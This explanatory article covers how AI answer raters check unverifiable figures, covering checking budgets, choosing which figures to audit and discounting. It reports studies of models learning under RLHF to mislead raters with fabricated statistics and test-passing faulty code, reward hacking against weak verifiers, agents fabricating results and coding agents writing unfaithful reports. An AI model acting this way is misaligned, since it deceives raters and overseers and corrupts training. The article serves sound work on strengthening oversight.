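# How raters check numbers they cannot easily verify, and how to discount those numbers

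## The rater's task and what makes a figure unverifiable

Companies that build AI language models depend on raters, who read a model's answers and score them or pick the better of two. The companies use these ratings to judge the model and train its successor. Many answers contain figures, meaning any number presented as fact, such as a count, rate, price, date or measurement. A figure is unverifiable when the rater cannot confirm or refute it with the time, access and knowledge available.

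A figure is unverifiable if the rater cannot check it, whether or not it is correct. A hospital accountant may be able to check in a minute a cost that a rater with a web browser could not check in a day, and many figures are correct even though nobody on the rating team can confirm them. But a rater who cannot tell a right figure from a wrong one tends to give both the same credit, and training then rewards the model equally for both.

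### How a score becomes training

In the usual arrangement a language model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a rater marks the better one. From many thousands of such verdicts the developer trains a reward model, a second model that takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. If answer A gets the reward r(A) and answer B gets r(B), the standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is

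P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50 percent. If one leads by two points, the probability that the rater prefers it is 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' verdicts. The language model then writes new answers, and the developer scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. After enough rounds, the language model produces more of the kinds of answers raters favored.

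Developers can use shorter methods. *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* (Smink, 2026) describes direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers in place of human raters, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write a dozen answers and use a reward model to choose one.

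An answer's accuracy affects the reward model only through the raters' verdicts. Suppose two answers differ only in that one says "about a quarter" and the other says "23.7 percent." The rater can't trace either figure and prefers the one with decimals. Fitting the reward model to that verdict raises the reward for decimals. The data would be the same if the rater had looked up the figure and found it correct.

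A single score for a whole answer adds to the problem, because it rewards an invented figure along with the rest of an otherwise good answer. Smink distinguishes outcome reward models, which give this kind of score, from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Process reward models cost more to train because they need labels for every step.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) graded systems that search the web and write long reports. An LLM judge scored each report for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, while a separate procedure tested whether the cited web pages supported its claims. Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 came second on the four quality criteria. One of its essays said the family fund of the investor Duan Yongping had an audited return of 30.2 percent a year from 2003 to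 2023. Duan invests privately and detailed results are generally not public, so the researchers judged the figure a likely fabrication. None of the four criteria tests whether a figure is true, and a judge could take a precise long-run return as a sign of depth, though the ranking does not prove that this figure raised the model's score.

### Why figures are a special case

Most readers recognise "the scheme was popular" as a loose judgement, and it takes almost no time to rate. A figure either matches some record or does not, but checking it takes more work than it seems to. The rater has to work out exactly what the figure measures, including the unit, year and population, then find a source likely to carry it and the right line or table within that source, and finally compare the two numbers to make sure they describe the same thing. This takes minutes when it goes well, and an answer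 can contain dozens of figures.

A precise figure also looks as if somebody measured it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues at UCLA in which volunteers read other people's answers to geography questions. The volunteers thought people who answered "20.85 miles" were more confident than people who answered "21 miles". In a price-guessing game, volunteers preferred advisers who suggested amounts like $63 to those who suggested $60.

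It is less certain that this carries over to machine-written text. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, gave participants the price of a DVD player as $29.75 or $30. The precise price influenced their later estimates more than the round one when they were told it came from the retailer, but not when they were told a computer program had averaged it across several shops. A chatbot is a program, but it writes in sentences as an adviser would, so readers may well treat its decimals as they would a person's.

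### What a check takes

How hard a figure is to check depends largely on where it came from. In studying models that reason over supplied documents, Smink separates numbers copied from the documents, numbers derived from other numbers, and numbers that come from the model's memory. A rater with the same documents can look for a copied number and can redo a derivation. A number from memory has no source the rater can trace, so the rater has to check it from scratch.

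The easiest check is to redo the arithmetic with the figures in the text. One model in Smink's study worked from a news item that put the revenue of Lagos at 267 billion naira for six months, or 44.5 billion a month. Dividing 267 by 6 confirms the average. The model then called 44.5 billion "significantly lower" than 700 million, a mistake that any rater can catch without opening a source. The division cannot show whether the 267 billion figure was right.

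The next group is figures that a rater can check with one search, such as the population of a city, the date of a law, or the list price of a car. The check takes a few minutes and some care with years and units.

Other figures have a record that the rater cannot reach or cannot interpret. It may be behind a paywall, in a company's accounts, or in a technical field where only a specialist would know which of three published values applies. Duan's returns probably belong in this group, since somebody must have the fund's accounts. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with AI agents that carry a scientific project from hypothesis to written report. The researchers ran eight systems on 100 tasks each and gave an AI judge the code, logs and data from every run. In 60.5 percent of the runs, the judge found claims in the report that nothing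 the agent had executed could support. A rater with only the report could not have noticed this, because the evidence against those claims was in the other files.

Finally, for some figures, nobody ever did the counting or measuring, so there is no record or true value to refute them with. The agents that Fei and colleagues studied sometimes reported results for experiments that had never taken place. The judge found fabricated metrics or tables in 3 of 100 runs for each of the two best systems on this measure, and in 36 of 100 for the worst.

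A rater's search can come up empty because no record of the figure exists, because the rater can't access the record, or because the rater searched poorly for a figure that is in a public database. These cases look the same to the rater, so an empty search justifies the verdict "unconfirmed" but seldom "false".

### Four kinds of fault

An invented figure has no basis. Duan's 30.2 percent is probably one, and according to the same essay, Duan built a $60 million position in Apple shares within six weeks. Inventions of this sort often sound like inside knowledge, which makes them attractive to readers and nearly impossible to check.

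A misattributed figure is a real number attached to the wrong thing. Smink calls this a scoping error: a model ties a quantity to the wrong subject, period, unit, population, condition or source. One company's accounts gave a year-end balance of $1,171 million for 2014 and $1,701 million for 2013, and a model reported $1,701 million for 2014. A rater who searches the accounts for "1,701" will find it and may stop there. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe a case that takes more work to check. An agent was estimating the Chinese market for the carbon strips through which metro trains draw their current. It assumed about six replacements a year, which was a real figure from a 2017 report, but the report was about high-speed trains. Faults of this kind appeared in more than a quarter of the question-answering traces covered by Smink's human annotation.

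False precision means giving more digits, or a narrower range, than the evidence supports. Suppose an answer cites a survey of 1,000 residents and reports that 52.37 percent favour a new tram line. In a sample that size, chance alone can move the result by about 3 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031), so the decimals carry no information and it is uncertain whether a majority favours the line. The problem predates chatbots. *Surveying the Landscape of Numbers in U.S. News* (Voiklis, Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2022) relays a long-standing complaint among economists that official statistics do not deal properly with sampling error, which leaves journalists reporting small movements that may mean nothing. Looking up a figure does not always expose false precision, because the source may give the same extra digits.

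When a figure is correct but unsourced, the fault is the missing source. One claim in Smink's material is that police in the United States shot and killed nearly 1,000 people between April 2020 and April 2021. The dataset labels the claim as supported by the evidence. But the period covers parts of two calendar years, and the evidence supplied with the claim gave a count only for 2020, which was 1,021. For 2021, it included only the remark that officers had killed roughly 16 times as many civilians as the 73 officers who were shot dead. A model multiplied 73 by 16, added the result to 1,021 and got 2,189, which made the true claim look like a gross understatement. A hurried rater could easily make the same mistake.

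Because of this last kind of fault, treating every unverifiable figure as false would be a poor rule. It would penalize true and useful numbers along with invented ones, and training would push the model towards answers with no numbers in them. Giving every unverifiable figure full credit would reward invention. Discounting is a middle course in which the rater scores an answer as if its unsupported figures were absent. The figures then earn no credit, and the rater avoids marking as wrong a number that may be correct.

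### Twenty figures and fifteen minutes

In an invented example, a rater judges a chatbot's answer to a town council that asked whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The answer reads well and recommends the change. It gives 20 figures without sources, of which 18 are right and two are wrong.

| What a check takes | Figures in the bus answer | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the page | Fleet distance of 2,000,000 km a year; 800,000 litres of diesel a year; diesel bill of $1.2 million; 2.4 million kWh of electricity a year; electricity bill of $360,000; energy saving of $840,000 a year; extra purchase cost of $10 million | 7 |
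| One search | 40 buses; 50,000 km per bus a year; 40 litres of diesel per 100 km; $1.50 per litre; 1.2 kWh per km; $750,000 per electric bus; $500,000 per diesel bus; winter range of 310 km; battery loss of 2 percent a year | 9 |
| Expert access | $0.15 per kWh under the town's supply contract; $1.9 million quote for chargers; grid connection of 2.6 megawatts | 3 |
| Impossible, no record exists | Maintenance costs 23.7 percent lower in a neighbouring town's trial | 1 |

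The winter range of 310 km is misattributed, because the manufacturer publishes that figure for mild weather. If a council planned its January timetable around it, buses would stop before reaching the depot. The maintenance figure is invented, since the neighbouring town never held a trial.

The rater has 15 minutes for the answer. Reading it takes 3, which leaves 12 for checks at 3 minutes each, so the checking budget, the number of figures the rater can check in one answer, is 4. (The flat three minutes is a simplification, since redoing a multiplication is quicker and getting the charger quote could take days.) The other sixteen figures will go unchecked. If the rater uses all four checks on the arithmetic, the rater will find every sum correct and miss both errors. Checking the winter range will expose the mistake if the rater reads the conditions printed beside the number. Checking the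 23.7 percent will take three minutes and produce no evidence for or against it.

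## How often raters check figures and how often wrong ones pass

The rater of the bus answer had 15 minutes, but many paid raters have had less. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, described the contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They worked for companies such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes per answer, and the subjects ranged from medication doses to state laws.

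Google's guidelines required only light checking. Raters had to make sure an answer contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but they could rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search. For helpfulness scores, the guidelines included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one worked example, the chatbot answered a question about who Michael Jackson was and gave 1983 as the release year of his film *Moonwalker*, five years too early. The guidelines noted the mistake and classed it as minor in the context of the question.

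That view is defensible for a film date. But a rater can only call an error minor after finding it, and a rater who skips the search will miss serious errors along with trivial ones. Another example in the same instructions concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, where a wrong figure could hurt someone.

Google told Bloomberg, which first published the article, that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy. It also said ratings did not directly affect the chatbot's output and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. If so, a later check could still have caught a wrong figure that a rater let through.

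### What a deadline leaves for checking

A simple formula converts a deadline into a checking budget:

budget = (time allowed − reading time) / time per check, rounded down

The table applies it to the bus answer, with three minutes for reading and three for each check. The last column is for a rater comparing two answers of that length.

| Time allowed | Checks on one answer (20 figures) | Checks on a pair (40 figures) |
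|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 9 | 8 |

With a three-minute deadline, the rater has just enough time to read one of the two answers. If the answers are short enough to read in 30 seconds each, a five-minute deadline leaves time for one check.

More recent accounts also describe five-minute deadlines. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA (a union of workers at Google's parent company) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. One interviewee, a contractor on Google projects, checked facts all day with five minutes for each task, while the employer monitored how long the work took. Another had worked for the platform Outlier, where some tasks with a five-minute target involved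 reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback.

In the survey, 69 percent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group thought the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 percent at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else because of the time limit, and 33 percent did so every week. Time limits also affect which answers get rated, and long answers full of figures are probably among the first that raters skip.

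Pay can discourage checking even when raters are free to work past the estimated time. A worker at the vendor Telus told the interviewers that time beyond the estimate went unpaid. The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour, so a five-minute task pays $1.25. A rater who spends three more unpaid minutes looking up a figure earns $1.25 for eight minutes' work, or about $9.40 an hour. The Outlier worker said that on some projects a task expired at the maximum time and the worker got nothing.

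The survey is weak evidence about how common these conditions are. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and some respondents had jobs that do not involve rating answers, such as content moderation. Respondents also gave only their opinions about accuracy, and nobody measured their errors. Google disputed the claim in Alba's article that an automated system flagged contractors who exceeded their time targets, and said that Appen was responsible for its employees' performance reviews.

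### Questions outside the rater's field

When only a specialist can judge a figure, one remedy is to let raters skip the task. Contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that evaluates answers from Google's Gemini model, used to be able to do this if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics.

Google stopped letting contractors skip prompts outside their expertise in December 2024, according to internal guidance that the news site TechCrunch obtained. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were now to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent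 form. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

In Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), a Google spokesperson replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. The spokesperson added that ratings do not directly affect Google's algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. A person with no medical training can indeed tell whether an answer about a drug is clear and well organised.

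Combining those judgements into one score is risky because high marks for clarity can raise the score of an answer containing a dose that the rater couldn't assess. The rater's note is the only record of this. A developer could use such notes to exclude these ratings from any measure of accuracy. Otherwise, the score looks the same as one from a pharmacist who checked the dose.

Twenty percent of the workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed said that several times a day they received tasks they were not adequately trained for. Another 26 percent said this happened several times a week. An interviewee with a PhD said that one company had looked for biology experts and then given them the same work as everyone else.

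### Raters who use AI

A rater with five minutes to check an unfamiliar subject may be tempted to ask a chatbot. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (September 2026) reported that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts and helped train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI tools. Their agencies manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such use. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, compares these workers to the thousands of raters who help Google test its search results, and credits the original story to 404 Media.

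These contractors may have used AI to write comments or prompts rather than to check figures. Given the reports, though, a developer can't assume that a human rating reflects a human's own check. A rater who asks a chatbot about a figure and accepts the reply will pass a wrong figure whenever the chatbot makes the same mistake as the model under review.

### A wrong figure in a car comparison

Judging by reports on their working conditions, raters probably leave many figures unchecked, but the reports don't give a miss rate (the share of wrong items a rater accepts). Two experiments give miss rates for people in roughly similar positions, though neither measured how often professional raters accept invented figures.

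The more relevant experiment is the first of two in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). The Microsoft researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants imagined running a delivery service and had to choose between two sport utility vehicles. The better one had more cargo space (with the rear seats folded down) per unit of length, so each choice depended on four measurements and two divisions.

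Some participants, chosen at random, had an ordinary search engine. The rest had a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered questions in sentences. Everyone made five choices and could run up to ten searches for each. In the first four, the tool was usually right, and the two groups were about equally accurate, with 95 percent correct using the AI tool and 92 percent using ordinary search. The AI group was faster, averaging 1.6 minutes per choice against 3.4 for the search group.

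The fifth choice included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers picked because the AI tool tended to give its cargo space with the seats up instead of down. This error made the roomier vehicle look smaller. Of those using ordinary search, 93 percent chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of those using the AI tool.

The 47 percent understates how readily people accepted the wrong figure, because not everyone received it. The tool's reply depended on how the participant worded the question. The results for the 51 people in the AI group break down as follows:

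| Searches made | Received accurate information and chose correctly | Received wrong information and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 23 |
| Two | 6 | 4 |
| Four or more | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 27 |

All 24 people who received accurate information from the tool chose the right car, and all 27 who received wrong information chose the wrong one. None of the 27 asked again about a particular car or measurement. The miss rate in this group was 100 percent. With only 27 people, the true rate could be somewhat lower, but if it were below about 90 percent, 27 misses in a row would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring (0.895^27 ≈ 0.05).

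The cargo figure could be checked. Nearly everyone with an ordinary search engine got the comparison right, typically within a few minutes. Since people accepted a figure they could have checked, there is little reason to expect more resistance to unverifiable figures.

After the last choice, participants in both groups rated the reliability of the results from 1 to 5, and the averages were about the same. The AI tool scored 4.41 for overall experience, and ordinary search scored 3.10. Training on those scores would have favoured the tool that had just misled more than half of its users.

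Several features of the experiment probably raised the miss rate. Participants were shopping for a car, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. The wrong figure came after four rounds in which the tool had usually been reliable, when the researchers expected trust to be highest. Participants received a flat $4, so extra searches took time without earning them more. A rater told to check accuracy would presumably be more suspicious, though a rater on a five-minute target has a similar reason to stop early.

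The experiment also used an old model, GPT-3.5, in spring 2023. A current model may well get the 4Runner right. People would then see fewer wrong figures, but they would not be better at noticing the ones that remain, and a longer record of correct answers could make them less careful. In a second experiment, highlighting doubtful figures prompted more people to check.

### How training changes the miss rate

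The raters' task also keeps changing, because the model learns from their verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects raters' accuracy in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on the output of a reward model.

One part of the study used reading questions, each with two possible answers and a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. A language model chose one answer and argued for it. The researchers already knew the correct answer because several people had worked it out without a time limit.

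The raters were 35 freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students by their own account. They had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, which is enough time to read a fifth of the passage at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. They were much like a rater with 20 figures and time to check four. Unlike many paid raters, they were paid more for accuracy, earning $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

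The researchers tested the model on 250 randomly chosen questions before and after training, without telling the raters which version they saw. They trained it separately with two reward models. One was specific to the task and based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other was general and based on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. In a parallel study, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

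| Task | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after | All verdicts wrong before | All verdicts wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The miss rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but raters' approval of its answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task.

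On the reading questions, raters ended up accepting about two thirds of the wrong answers, more than the half they would have accepted by tossing a coin. The model's arguments had become more consistent and its made-up evidence more plausible, which moved raters towards the wrong choice. More raters also declared full confidence in wrong answers, so asking them how confident they were would have been a poor way to find the bad verdicts.

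A higher miss rate also weakens the next round of training. Suppose raters approve 80 percent of correct answers. If they approve 41 percent of wrong ones, a model gains 39 percentage points of approval by being right. If they approve 65 percent of wrong ones, it gains only 15, and a modest improvement in style could be worth as much. (The 80 percent is an assumption for illustration.)

The researchers also trained a version of the model with actual correctness as the reward. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the damage, and that training does not have to make errors harder to spot.

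In one example, the model had to say whether redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read, would improve publications or increase publishers' funds. Before training, it chose the wrong answer, publishers' funds, and defended it with a general argument. After training, it chose the same answer but added what looked like quotations from the passage, full of statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. According to these statistics, open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one, and would increase Australia's output by $25.8 million, or 0.03 percent. The rater agreed with the model and gave the statistics as part of the reason.

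The rater could have questioned those figures without looking anything up. If $25.8 million were 0.03 percent of Australia's output, the whole economy would be worth $86 billion (25.8 million / 0.0003). But according to the same text, the Australian government spent $10.3 billion on research and development, which would be 12 percent of such an economy. Even correct figures would not have shown that publishers gain money, because all of them were about national economies.

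This is a single case, and the miss rates in the table cover wrong answers of every kind, so they can't serve as estimates for figures. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and early 2024. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size. It fits earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite, including 2023 work by Tom Hosking and colleagues, in which people tended to approve flawed answers that sounded assertive. Precise figures may have a similar effect, since readers in Oppenheimer's experiments took them as a sign of confidence.

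### Whether more time would help

The two experiments can't show whether the deadlines caused all of this, because neither assigned different time limits at random. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes for reading questions and ten for programs. The miss rate was lower for programs, but the tasks and the raters were different too.

How people used their time and searches gives some indirect clues. The freelancers used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, so they would probably have used more time if they had it. The students, on average, did not run out of time. They spent 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, but their error rate still rose by 14 percentage points. In the car experiment, 30 of the 51 people with the AI tool stopped after one search, although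 they had nine left.

People check a figure when they have time and some reason to doubt it, and a longer deadline gives them only the time. The budgets in the table above are best read as upper limits, because a rater who finds an answer convincing may submit a score with several checks unused.

Giving the people who supply the training data more time may not be enough either. The task-specific reward model learned from the verdicts of evaluators who had no time limit, yet training on that reward model produced the jump from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. Those verdicts would have contained some errors, and the reward model would have added others by imitating the verdicts imperfectly.

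A direct test would randomly assign raters time limits of perhaps 5, 15 and 30 minutes, give them all the same answers with the same wrong figures, and record how many figures each rater looked up. If raters given more time did not check more figures, the money for longer deadlines would be better spent on instructions or pay.

### Checks that a model learns to pass

The programming half of the study covers raters who do check, but always in the same way. In a pilot, the researchers found that people tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs and avoided complicated ones such as very large numbers. They then imitated this habit by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

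This crude reward matched the raters' verdicts almost as well as two human raters matched each other. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. The verdicts correlated less with actual correctness, at 0.49, so they were a better guide to whether a program passed two easy tests than to whether it worked.

Before training, a faulty program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, faulty programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while the original model's passed 58.3 percent. The rater caught the error in the original model's program but approved the trained model's. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which left raters more dependent on their tests.

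The reward in this experiment imitated raters' habits, so a real rating programme might produce a weaker effect. But the same thing could happen with figures. If every rater of the bus answer spends the checking budget on its sums, training will reward correct arithmetic and will not penalise the misattributed winter range or the invented maintenance saving.

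## Choosing which figures to check when there is time for only a few

With four checks for the twenty figures in the bus answer, the rater needs a rule for choosing the four. Most people would probably pick the easy ones, which a model can learn to get right. A better procedure has four steps:

1. List every figure in the answer, counting a repeated figure once.
2. Mark the figures on which the conclusion depends.
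3. Check the marked figures, starting with the one that would do most damage if it were wrong.
4. Draw the remaining checks at random from the unmarked figures. If the marked figures would use up the whole budget, keep at least one check for the draw.

The support for this procedure comes from auditing practice, a few experiments on model training and some arithmetic, not from a direct trial with raters.

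### Finding the figures that matter

A figure matters if a plausible error in it would change the recommendation. The electric buses in the example cost $10 million more than diesel ones, and the chargers add $1.9 million. At $840,000 a year, the energy saving takes about 14 years to cover these extra costs (11.9 / 0.84). Suppose a bus lasts 12 years. The purchase pays off only if maintenance is cheaper too, so the recommendation depends on the claimed 23.7 percent maintenance saving. It also depends on the winter range, because a bus that can't finish its route can't replace a diesel one. A 10 percent error in the price of an electric bus would change the payback time by more than three years, compared with seven or eight months for the same error in the price of electricity. The rater therefore chooses to check the maintenance saving, the winter range and the price of the bus.

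The checks show that the winter range figure is misattributed but can't confirm the maintenance saving, so the rater discounts the saving. Without it, the buses don't pay for themselves, and the recommendation loses its support.

Each check can change which figures still matter. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026), a theoretical paper on school places, calls an applicant's priority claim "pivotal" if it could still affect who gets in. In one example, once a school confirms one student's claim, she gets the seat whether or not a rival's unchecked claim is true, so one check is enough. In the worst case, every claim stays pivotal until the school has checked them all. Likewise, once the rater knows that the winter range is wrong, the recommendation fails whatever the exact price of the bus, so the rater can use the check planned for the price on a randomly drawn figure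 instead.

People who review other kinds of work also prioritize claims by their consequences. According to *Attacks by Content* (2025), human fact-checkers often start with the most harmful claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found unfaithful claims in 37.24 percent of a sample of reports that AI programming agents wrote about their own work. One report gave a wrong count, but its comparison of directories was still usable. Another wrongly claimed that a new fix was already part of a set of changes, so a user could have believed that code merged an hour earlier contained the fix. The paper advises reviewers to concentrate on claims that determine what people accept, merge or deploy.

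### Leaving some checks to chance

If raters checked only the important figures, a model could get the others wrong without penalty, and training could teach it to exploit that. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite a string of digits according to rules, using an automatic checker that looked only at the last two digits. After training, 99.4 percent of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2 percent were entirely correct. When the researchers added a correction based on full audits of a random quarter of the accepted answers, correctness reached 95.2 percent. Auditing every accepted answer raised it only to 97.2 percent.

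The set-up made cheating easy. Each prompt contained a hint with the wrong first digits and the correct last two, and the researchers had already trained the model on some answers like this. A chatbot would probably take much longer to learn which figures raters ignore.

People can exploit predictable checks too. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* describes an experiment in which auditors played a game with several accounts to examine. They tended to concentrate on the accounts that looked risky, which would let a dishonest manager misstate the ones that looked safe. When prompted to think about what managers would expect, the auditors checked more, and almost all of the extra checking was on the "low-risk" accounts.

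Random selection is not always enough. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that solved programming problems and sometimes cheated by supplying its own test. At the start, it cheated on about a quarter of its attempts. The researchers audited up to a third of the attempts that passed a quick test and penalised the cheats they caught. When they picked single attempts at random, cheating rose to between 46 and 56 percent. When they started with problems on which few attempts had passed, cheating fell almost to zero with about half as many audits.

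The difference arises because the training method rewards each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, so cheating gets the largest boost when the other attempts fail. In a second task, random audits did suppress cheating once the researchers raised the penalty to offset the small chance of being caught. Both experiments concern which answers to audit, so they support random checks of figures within an answer only by analogy. But they suggest that if most answers to a question look poor and one looks good, the rater should examine the good one first.

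### How auditors combine the two rules

Like raters, financial auditors can't check every figure. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets their rules. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor first decides how large an error the accounts could contain without being materially wrong. The auditor then examines individually any item for which the risk of sampling is unacceptable, such as one whose error alone could exceed this limit, and samples from the rest, where every item must have a chance of being selected. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* also requires auditors to make some of their testing unpredictable, for example by including amounts too small to be selected under their usual approach.

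Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, auditors can project results from a sample to the whole population, but not results from hand-picked items. If a sample of 50 items from a population of 1,000 contains overstatements totaling $3,000, the estimate for all 1,000 is $60,000. A rater who checks one random figure per answer learns little about that answer, but a developer can pool the checks from many answers. If raters found that 60 of 1,000 randomly chosen figures were wrong, the model's error rate for unmarked figures would be about 6 percent, give or take 1.5 points.

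Such an estimate needs a random draw. The PCAOB also accepts haphazard selection, but a rater in a hurry would probably favour figures that are easy to look up. Software can number the figures and pick one at random after the model has written the answer.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the rater checks four figures and finds no errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much confidence the whole answer then deserves.

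Let the answer contain n figures, of which f are wrong, and let the rater pick b of them at random. The number of possible selections is C(n, b), the number of ways to choose b things from n. Only C(n − f, b) of these selections avoid every wrong figure. If each check is accurate, the chance that a faulty answer passes is

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

For the bus answer, with n = 20, f = 2 and b = 4, the probability that the rater misses both errors is 3,060 / 4,845, or 0.63.

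The predictive value of a pass is the probability that an answer is free of errors, given that the figures checked were all right. If p is the probability that it was free of errors before any check, Bayes' rule gives

predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose a rater checks four figures in each of 200 answers. Each answer contains twenty figures. Half the answers are clean, and the other half have two wrong figures each. All 100 clean answers pass, and so do about 63 of the faulty ones. A pass therefore raises the rater's confidence that an answer is clean from 50 percent to 61 percent (100 of 163). If nine in ten of the model's answers were clean to begin with, a pass would raise confidence from 90 percent to 93 percent.

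A rater can also check a wrong figure and accept it, like someone who finds "1,701" in a company's accounts and overlooks the year. Suppose checks catch only 70 percent of the wrong figures they cover (a developer can measure the true share by planting errors). The four checks include neither wrong figure with probability 0.632, one of them with probability 0.337 and both with probability 0.032. The chance of a pass is then

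0.632 + 0.337 × 0.3 + 0.032 × 0.3² ≈ 0.74

and the predictive value drops to 0.58.

The result for accurate checks, 0.63, also holds if the rater chooses all four figures by importance, provided that errors are equally likely to be anywhere. Checking important figures first then detects just as many errors and prevents more harm. It detects fewer if training has pushed the errors into figures that raters don't mark. Suppose two errors are both in unmarked figures. If the rater checks three marked figures and one chosen at random from the other 17, the probability of missing both errors is 15/17, or 0.88. If the rater checks two marked figures and two chosen at random from the other 18, it is 0.78. A developer who sees errors collecting among unmarked figures should have raters choose more of their checks at random.

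### Padding with true figures

Checking a fixed number of claims works less well as answers get longer. Bańka and Chudziak tested this with artificial answers built from two benchmarks, FEVEROUS and FEVER, which label claims by whether evidence supports them. Each faulty answer had a fixed number of bad claims, and the rest were supported. With two bad claims and five checks, lengthening the answer from 10 to 80 claims raised the pass rate of faulty answers from 0.22 to 0.88. The probability that a passing answer had no bad claims fell from 0.82 to 0.53, barely above the 0.50 they had assumed before any check.

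The formula gives the values between these extremes and the number of checks needed to reach a chosen predictive value. The table assumes two wrong figures in a faulty answer and a starting probability of 0.5.

| Figures in the answer | Chance that a faulty answer passes 5 checks | Predictive value of that pass | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
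| 20 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

The rater has to check about half of the figures to reach 0.8 and two thirds to reach 0.9, whatever the length.

This may surprise an auditor, since under the PCAOB's sampling standard the size of the population has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the population is very small. But auditors are usually estimating a rate or a total. If 60 randomly chosen items contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 5 percent (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05), whether there are 1,000 items or 100,000. Two wrong figures among 80 is an error rate of only 2.5 percent, which might be tolerable in a ledger but not to a council whose timetable depends on one of the two.

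Padding can therefore raise a faulty answer's score. If the bus answer included another 20 true figures about the history of the town's buses, its chance of passing four checks would rise from 0.63 to 0.81, even though its errors would remain.

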